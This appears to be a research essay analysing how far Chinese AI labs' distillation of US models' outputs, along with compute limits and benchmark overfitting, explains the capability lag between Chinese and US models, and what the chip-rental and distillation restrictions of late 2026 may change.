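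Several Chinese companies therefore likely trained on US models' outputs. Elon Musk admitted in court that the US company xAI had also used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

The volume of distillation is less certain than the fact that it happened. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, so the true totals may be higher. But some of that traffic may not have been training data, because the US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its ordinary software work.

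### Volume is a poor guide to the gain

These quantities of text are small. Even the highest estimate for Alibaba, 290 billion tokens, is less than 1 per cent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. But text from a strong model can be far more useful per token than web text, so the share is a poor guide to the effect.

The US agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the missing amount is probably small. At a dollar per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would add less than 3 per cent to the published figure, although DeepSeek may have collected much more data from other companies' models. If the agencies mean what US companies spent developing the models that generated the data, the missing amount could be enormous, but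 by that standard every developer that learns from a rival's model or published research has understated its costs.

Experiments on small models also show only a loose relation between volume and gain. In *TIP* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters under a teacher with 8 billion. They varied the share of the student's tokens that the teacher supervised, giving priority to the tokens about which the student was least certain. The student's accuracy was:

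| Test | All tokens | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.7% | 78.6% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.9% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.4% | 20.7% | 21.5% | 19.2% |

Halving the supervision slightly improved the scores on all three tests. Cutting it tenfold lowered the MATH-500 score by six points and each AIME score by less than one point. In *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026), supervising a well-chosen 1 to 5 per cent of tokens matched or beat full supervision in several settings.

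Length matters more when the teacher writes text itself. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by having a teacher write part of an answer and a student finish it. The student alone succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. One token from the teacher added 1.4 percentage points, 16 tokens added 3.3, and 128 added 16.5. When the teacher wrote the rest of the answer, the gain was about 80 points. This measures help during a single answer, not what a student retains after training. Still, the teacher's advantage was spread over long stretches of reasoning, so a count of exchanges without their length is a poor measure of what a developer obtained.

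The four companies that Anthropic named don't show a clear relation between volume and capability either. Moonshot's K3 had a higher ECI score than any Alibaba model by September, although Anthropic attributed more than eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba. Four companies are too few to show whether the two are related, and Anthropic's counts leave out anything the companies took from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

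None of these experiments trained a frontier-size model twice, once with a closed model's outputs and once without. That comparison would measure how much distillation helped, but only a company with frontier-scale compute could run it.

### The release-date floor

A developer can't copy a model it has no access to. If a student learns only by copying public models, it will come out later than its newest teacher by at least:

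minimum lag = time to collect the outputs + time to train on them + time to release the student

A developer can start distilling a new model very soon after its release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lambert writes in Interconnects that he thinks Z.ai takes days, not months, to release a finished model. Training therefore accounts for most of the minimum lag. Epoch AI estimates that a new model might take about three months to train, but a developer that only adds post-training to an existing model could need much less time.

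A student model that doesn't reach its teacher's level trails it by more than the time between their releases. If the US frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, each point of shortfall adds almost a month. Kimi K3 came out 37 days, or 1.2 months, after Claude Fable 5. It scored 157.3, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 at 160. That shortfall adds about 2.3 months, for a total lag of about 3.5 months. Epoch AI's rule gives 4.4 months, because US scores rose unusually slowly that spring.

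The dates also limit how much K3 could have learned from Fable 5. Pre-training a very large model takes months, so data from Fable 5 could have entered only near the end of K3's training. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 came out. If this unverified claim is true, Fable 5 could have improved only later versions of K3.

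Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of published evidence for the K3 accusation. There is some indirect evidence. According to the Russian news site The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it doesn't show which version wrote the text, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately or found it on the web.

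The US agencies' list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1 has a similar problem with dates. The 12 US models on it include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek continued to update.

Of the models on the agencies' list, DeepSeek could have used only the older ones, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to train the original R1, and neither was a reasoning model. R1 scored more than 13 ECI points higher than GPT-4. Copying the older models' answers may have helped DeepSeek, but it can't explain R1's reasoning ability by itself. DeepSeek may also have learned from o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, which the agencies don't list.

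Z.ai's case is also hard to reconcile with efficient copying. The agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) does not name the Z.ai model that benefited. GPT-5.5 came out 54 days before GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.8 19 days before. GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Either the data came too late to help GLM-5.2 much, or Z.ai transferred only part of its teachers' ability.

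The minimum lag applies only to what a student copies. A developer can distil each skill from whichever US model is best at it, and the combined student could beat all its teachers on an index. The developer can also improve the student through its own reinforcement learning. K3's lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding must have come from one of these methods, other training data, or a difference in taste among the voters, since copying Fable 5 alone would at best have produced a tie.

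Companies that withhold their strongest models lengthen the minimum lag. Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview. But only selected partners had access to that model, so a Chinese developer without access had to wait two months for the related Fable 5 before it could start copying.

### A main cause or a minor aid

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core" of Chinese companies' AI development. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, concluded that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

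The agencies' inference is weak because the amount of copying shows how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped them. A company with little compute has good reason to collect cheap outputs even if they shorten its development by only a few weeks.

Lambert's article on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 argues that distillation is not the major factor. Z.ai credits extra post-training, and Lambert says that a company can't simply distil reinforcement-learning environments, the infrastructure to run them, or the algorithms for combining them. He thinks the biggest reason Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier is that they release models quickly, which lets them keep improving their scores while US companies are still testing.

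Part of Lambert's argument doesn't hold. Anthropic says the companies it accused wanted Claude's answers to train on directly, or wanted Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A teacher can therefore supply the tasks and the grades, even though it can't supply the infrastructure. Z.ai's claim that it only did more post-training is also compatible with distillation, because a developer would use most of a teacher's answers and judgements in post-training.

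*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) takes a position close to Lambert's. It argues that synthetic data from frontier models gives a new model a good start in reasoning, especially if the developer uses it early, but that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and losing it would not set Chinese laboratories back very much. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* expects the loss to cause a temporary setback that would hurt independent start-ups most, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of data of their own.

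Seeing how far Chinese laboratories fall behind without access to US models could settle the disagreement, and the tighter defences of late 2026 may eventually provide such a test. Even then, Chinese companies could learn from each other. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to rely increasingly on open-weight teacher models, which are easier to modify and study. If one Chinese company distils Claude and publishes its model, the others can learn some of Claude's skills without access to Claude.

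scaling01 looked for the start of large-scale distillation by checking when Chinese progress sped up. Since August to October 2025, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index, even after a correction for the index's upper limit. But the ECI shows no such catch-up, and the agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024. The faster gains could also come from training for well-known tests, or from following only the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. scaling01 does not consider this a particularly good estimate and concludes that distillation is one of several causes.

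### How many months it could be worth

The formula for the capability lag allows an estimate of what distillation would have to contribute. Suppose it gives a Chinese model the same benefit as multiplying its effective compute by m. With a and c as the yearly growth rates of US algorithmic efficiency and compute, the lag shortens by:

reduction in months = 12 × ln m / (a + c)

| Benefit, as a multiple of effective compute | Reduction if efficiency triples each year | Reduction if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
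|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 0.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 2x | 3.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 4x | 6.2 months | 5.0 months |

If Chinese and US methods were otherwise equally good, distillation would have to multiply effective compute by 1.2 to 1.8 to bring the expected lag down to the measured seven months. If Chinese methods were four months behind, as the interval between o1-preview and R1 suggests, the multiple would have to be 2.2 to 2.6. No experiment has measured it. A doubling of effective compute is worth almost three ECI points, and a gain of that size seems possible for a developer that can use a frontier model's answers and judgements throughout post-training.

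A contribution from distillation of six months or more is much less plausible. Chinese models would then trail by about 13 months without distillation, and with a compute lag of 16 months, their own methods would have to be eight to ten months behind US ones. But DeepSeek reproduced the basic reasoning method in four months, apparently without a reasoning model to copy from, judging by the agencies' list.

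Distillation probably shortens the capability lag by one to three months. This estimate depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress and on the 16-month compute lag, which may have grown since January 2025. The estimate is for a typical leading Chinese model, and the effect could be close to zero for one company and considerably larger for another.

### Kimi K3's weakness in exploit development

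Distillation should help most with skills that appear freely in the teacher model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this explains why K3 did much better on general tests than on turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests of that kind, so Claude's outputs would contain few examples. The UK and US testers switched off such safeguards on the US models, so they measured an ability that ordinary users could hardly have copied.

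scaling01 proposes the same test more generally. Models that depend heavily on distillation should be unusually weak in hacking and in dangerous chemistry and biology, where US companies filter their models' answers. K3's hacking results fit this prediction, but other evidence does not:

- K3 was also far behind on FrontierMath's hardest problems. Safety filters don't block mathematics, so K3's weakness may extend to very hard tasks in general.
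- The agencies list OpenAI, Google and xAI models among Moonshot's teachers, so Claude's filters need not have determined what K3 could learn.
- CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model two months newer than GPT-5.2, which CAISI judged to be GLM-5.2's match overall. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, the opposite of what the theory predicts for a company that the agencies also accuse of distillation.
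- Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities.

The last two results don't fully refute the theory. Investigating incidents is ordinary defensive work that a US model would help with, while GLM-5.2 scored even lower than K3 at developing exploits. A filter that blocks only the most dangerous requests could produce this pattern, but so could a test in which finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it.

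Refusals can't explain K3's low score, because the model helped with attacks without objecting. Moonshot may have spent little effort on these skills, since it sells tools for coding and office work. Longer training on difficult tasks could also give the US models an advantage unrelated to filters. A better test would run US models of K3's general level, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, on the same exploit tasks with their safeguards off. If they scored about the same as K3, its weakness would reflect its general level. If they scored far higher, the filter explanation would become more plausible, although differences in training priorities could also explain the gap.

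Besides alleging distillation, Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, probably for training. If so, some of K3's strength came from compute, and the compute lag may be shorter than the published estimates suggest.

### Transferred skill and improved scores

If a student model learns a skill from its teacher and can use it on new problems, the measured capability lag is correct, even if the developer could not have produced the skill so quickly alone. If the student learns only to produce answers that suit familiar tests, the result is a form of overfitting.

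According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Kratsios's April memo described distilled products as appearing comparable on select benchmarks, which is closer to the second case. Other evidence, including K3's second place on Artificial Analysis's unpublished office tasks, supports the first. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks his company tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the US models' cost. US models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks. Neither result shows how much of the Chinese models' skill came from distillation.

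A model can also learn to succeed more often without becoming as efficient as a stronger one. In *Muted Distillation*, fine-tuning on worked examples raised the small Qwen model's success rate on office questions from 13.2 to 30.1 per cent. The large model, which served as the teacher in the paper's other experiments, scored 50.9 per cent. After fine-tuning, the small model wrote about 30,700 tokens per task, up from 24,400, while the large one wrote 19,900. scaling01 notes that K3 also reasons less efficiently than US models, which a score alone doesn't show.

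The one to three months attributed to distillation here cover only the skill it transfers. Any score inflation from distillation is already included in the estimate that overfitting shortens the measured lag by zero to two months.

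## Whether the capability lag follows the compute lag over time

Better training methods, distillation and overfitting can all shorten the capability lag, but compute still matters. If training compute has kept growing faster outside China than inside it, the compute lag has grown since January 2025, and the capability lag should have grown too, though by less.

### Both lags for the same models

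The table below gives the compute lag and the capability lag for four Chinese models. The compute lag is the time since the release of the first US model with more training compute, and the capability lag is the time since the release of the first US model with a higher ECI score. The table uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 2026 because DeepSeek published the figures used to estimate its training compute. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

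| Chinese model | Training compute (FLOP) | First US model with more compute | Compute lag | ECI | First US model with a higher score | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 22 months | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 28 months | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months |
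| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 32 months | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 37 months | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |

Both lags get longer with each model, as they would if capability followed compute. But GPT-4 was such a large jump in compute that every compute lag here is measured from it. Until a company trains a model with more compute than GPT-4, its compute lag grows by a month every month. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used more than twice as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, yet its compute lag was five months longer.

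The rise in the capability lag depends on which models are in the table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only the fifth-best Chinese model when it came out. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, had a lag of 5.0 months by the same rule. R1's lag is unusually short because o1 came out only five weeks before it. It would be 4.3 months if counted from o1-mini, the most recent record-setting US model that R1 beat.

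Averaging the lag over every day of a year, using the best Chinese model on each day, removes most of this selection. The measured lags below use the September data and Epoch AI's rule that scores within one point count as equal. The compute lags extend the January 2025 trends, under which the backward-looking lag grows by about four months a year. The expected capability lags are calculated from those compute lags, assuming that efficiency improves sixfold a year and that both countries have equally good methods.

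| Period | Compute lag on the January 2025 trends | Expected capability lag | Measured capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 months | 6.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 2025 | 18 months | 8.5 months | 4.1 months |
| January to August 2026 | 21 months | 10.0 months | 6.0 months |

The measured capability lag fell by three months in 2025, when the compute trend implied a rise of almost two. The 2024 average is high because, on these scores, no Chinese model came within a point of GPT-4 until June of that year. The 2025 average is low largely because DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method quickly. In those two years, how fast a new method spread affected the lag more than the trend in compute did.

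The lag then rose by two months in 2026, close to the expected 1.5, but one close prediction after a large miss is weak evidence that capability follows compute. The measured lag was four months shorter than expected. Distillation and overfitting could account for much of that difference, but Chinese compute may also have grown faster than the old trend. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US companies may not export to China. If he is right, some of these companies had better hardware than the export rules were meant to allow.

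### Why the trend claims disagree

Forecasts of the gap between Chinese and US models range from it never closing to it closing within about a year. They are based on different scales and periods.

CAISI says only that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, and it gives no slopes for the trend lines on its chart of the two countries' best models. Some readers took the chart to show a widening gap. On the chart's scale, which has no upper limit, the gap in points widens when both countries speed up, even if the lag in months stays the same. An eight-month lag equaled four ECI points at the pace of the older, non-reasoning models and equals about nine at the pace since September 2024.

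On the ECI, scaling01's trend lines to July 2026 never cross. The result depends heavily on Anthropic, which had the steepest line:

| Developer | ECI points gained per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 (18.1 without Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 |

Z.ai was improving faster than OpenAI, and slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the US frontier. If both rates held, Z.ai would catch up with that frontier around 2031. A difference of two points a year is too small to support a forecast that far ahead, so the ECI lines are better evidence that the gap is roughly constant than that China will never close it.

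Extrapolating scores on the Artificial Analysis index gives the opposite forecast. scaling01's trend lines for the US and China cross in late 2027, Moonshot's line passes Anthropic's in February 2027, and the notes at the end of the essay mention early 2027 for Chinese models overtaking US ones. The index's upper limit can't explain the crossing, because a follower on the same curve as the leader gets closer in points but never passes. The lines cross because Chinese scores have risen faster than US ones since August to October 2025. The forecast extends less than a year of data by more than a year, and the index favours agent tasks.

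Cloutier and colleagues used a third kind of scale to find that open models' catch-up time halves with each era. They gave the best model of each era a score of 100 and measured the others relative to it, so their scores can't show whether the gap grew from one era to the next. By the time open models matched the first closed model of an era, the US frontier had usually advanced. Cloutier and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 213 days in the first. Another halving would cut the catch-up time to two or three months, which is no longer than Epoch AI suggests training a new model might take on its own.

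Their explanation of why the gap moves in cycles is more useful than the forecast. A US company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. On this view, a trend line shows China catching up if it starts just after a jump and falling behind if it ends just after one.

Forecasts also go wrong when people extend a narrow result to all capabilities. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured predicts that "soon there won't be a gap at all". The article's account of the trend is based on AISI's estimates for open-weight models, and those estimates cover only cyber skills.

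### The restrictions of late 2026

In the last months of 2026, Chinese developers lost some of their access to both chips and US models' outputs. This is the closest thing to an experiment on what keeps the capability lag short.

Nvidia restricted chip rental to Chinese companies before the US government did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told cloud providers worldwide to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. The limit applied only to new contracts. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule, effective three days later, that requires a licence for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Providers that were already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission,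 according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what its developers can use to train the most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress, cited by Business Standard, puts the share of total compute at a quarter by the end of 2026.

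There are early signs that Chinese customers have pulled back. Ronit Jain, who runs the compute marketplace Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian data centres that had been selling to Chinese companies were seeking US buyers for their spare capacity. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* adds that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. But prices had already started falling in October, so the new rule can't be the only cause.

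Distillation also became harder. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Ahmed reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October.

Delays followed at two of the strongest Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. People familiar with the matter said the model was behind schedule, according to a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

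Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and a person who knows its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all its computing access abroad. That person expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot as well, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

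In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. A few weeks earlier, The Business Times had reported a record-low gap on LiveBench. The restrictions can't explain much of the 18-point gap. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro by October, so the November rule can't have affected it, and Anthropic's October defences came too late to have much effect.

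Artificial Analysis had also recently changed how it calculates the index. The original K3 scored 57 in July, ten points more than its successor did in November, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. The new version may be harder on Chinese models. Hindustan Times reports that Ihle's analysis found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six months on public ones. If the new index includes more tests that developers had not prepared for, the measured lag could grow by up to about four months without any change in the models. Converting the 18 points into months would require knowing when a US model would first have scored 47 on the new version.

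### What each explanation predicts for 2027

If the restrictions hold, the main explanations for the short capability lag lead to different forecasts. These figures are rough, and several of the effects could add up:

| Explanation | Expected change in the capability lag | Where the change should appear first |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve in both countries while the compute lag keeps growing at the old rate | about 2 months longer by the end of 2027 | gradually, at all Chinese developers |
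| Rented chips supported the largest Chinese models | up to about 3 months longer, but not until the end of 2028 | new large models from companies that rent abroad |
| Distillation supplied part of the skill | 1 to 3 months longer if the defences work | updates that add post-training to an existing model |
| Overfitting flattered Chinese scores | a sudden rise when an index adds new tests, then a gradual fall | new benchmarks, with little change on old ones |
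| Chinese developers have more efficient methods of their own | little change | companies that already train on Chinese chips |

The estimate for rented chips comes from ChinaTalk's model, which covers compute but not capability. In the model, every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping roughly half of China's rented compute. By the formula for the capability lag, six more months of compute lag adds 2.8 months to the capability lag if efficiency improves sixfold a year and 3.5 months if it triples.

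The effect could be much smaller. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ChinaTalk suspects that ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos, is the largest tenant of the biggest Malaysian sites. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly. Chinese developers are already exploring data centres in Europe and the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

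Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap within a year. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that developers had trained over 90 per cent of 130 notable Chinese language models on Western hardware. They expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage in compute for at least the rest of the decade. However, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. A strong V5 would be good evidence that Chinese developers can work around the loss of Nvidia chips.

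Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told VOA that the limits on distillation would matter first, because they affect post-training for the releases between flagships. The limits on rented chips would matter later, he said, because they affect the large pre-training runs that new flagships need. He expects the performance gap to widen in the near term.

### Why a few months of data are not enough

Z.ai's release schedule in the autumn doesn't fit this timing neatly. On 23 November, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, while GLM-5.5, a new and much larger model, was delayed. A compute shortage would produce this pattern, but Reuters' source blamed distillation safeguards for part of the delay. Both may have contributed, and one late model isn't enough to tell how much each did.

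Chinese labs were also short of compute before the rule. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that their releases of new models had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. A slowdown in early 2027 could therefore come from the older shortage, the new rule or the tighter defences.

Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because the companies that rent the most compute abroad are often the ones accused of distilling the most. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. MiniMax also rents a lot of compute abroad. Anthropic has accused all three of distilling Claude. If all three fell behind, the reason could be restrictions on renting compute abroad or restrictions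 on distillation.

DeepSeek is the most useful comparison, because Anthropic detected far fewer exchanges from it than from the other labs and it is moving to Huawei's chips. If DeepSeek kept pace while the others fell behind, the restrictions would be a likely cause, though it would still be hard to separate their effects. If DeepSeek also fell behind, the switch to Huawei's chips could be the cause.

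The expected effects are also about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. At the US frontier's pace, an increase of one to three months in the lag equals a loss of 1.2 to 3.5 ECI points, and the 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 alone is five points wide. The lag's ordinary fluctuations are just as large, and it ranged from 4.4 to 7.7 months between January and August 2026. If GLM-5.5 arrives four months late and no other Chinese model improves on the record in the meantime, the measured lag will rise by four months, whatever caused the delay.

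In July 2026, before most of the restrictions, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach an ECI of 161, the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027. If no Chinese model has done so by the end of that period, Chinese progress has probably slowed. Kimi K4 would come out at about that time on its possible new schedule. Identifying the cause of a slowdown would take several more releases from companies that lost only one of the two kinds of access.
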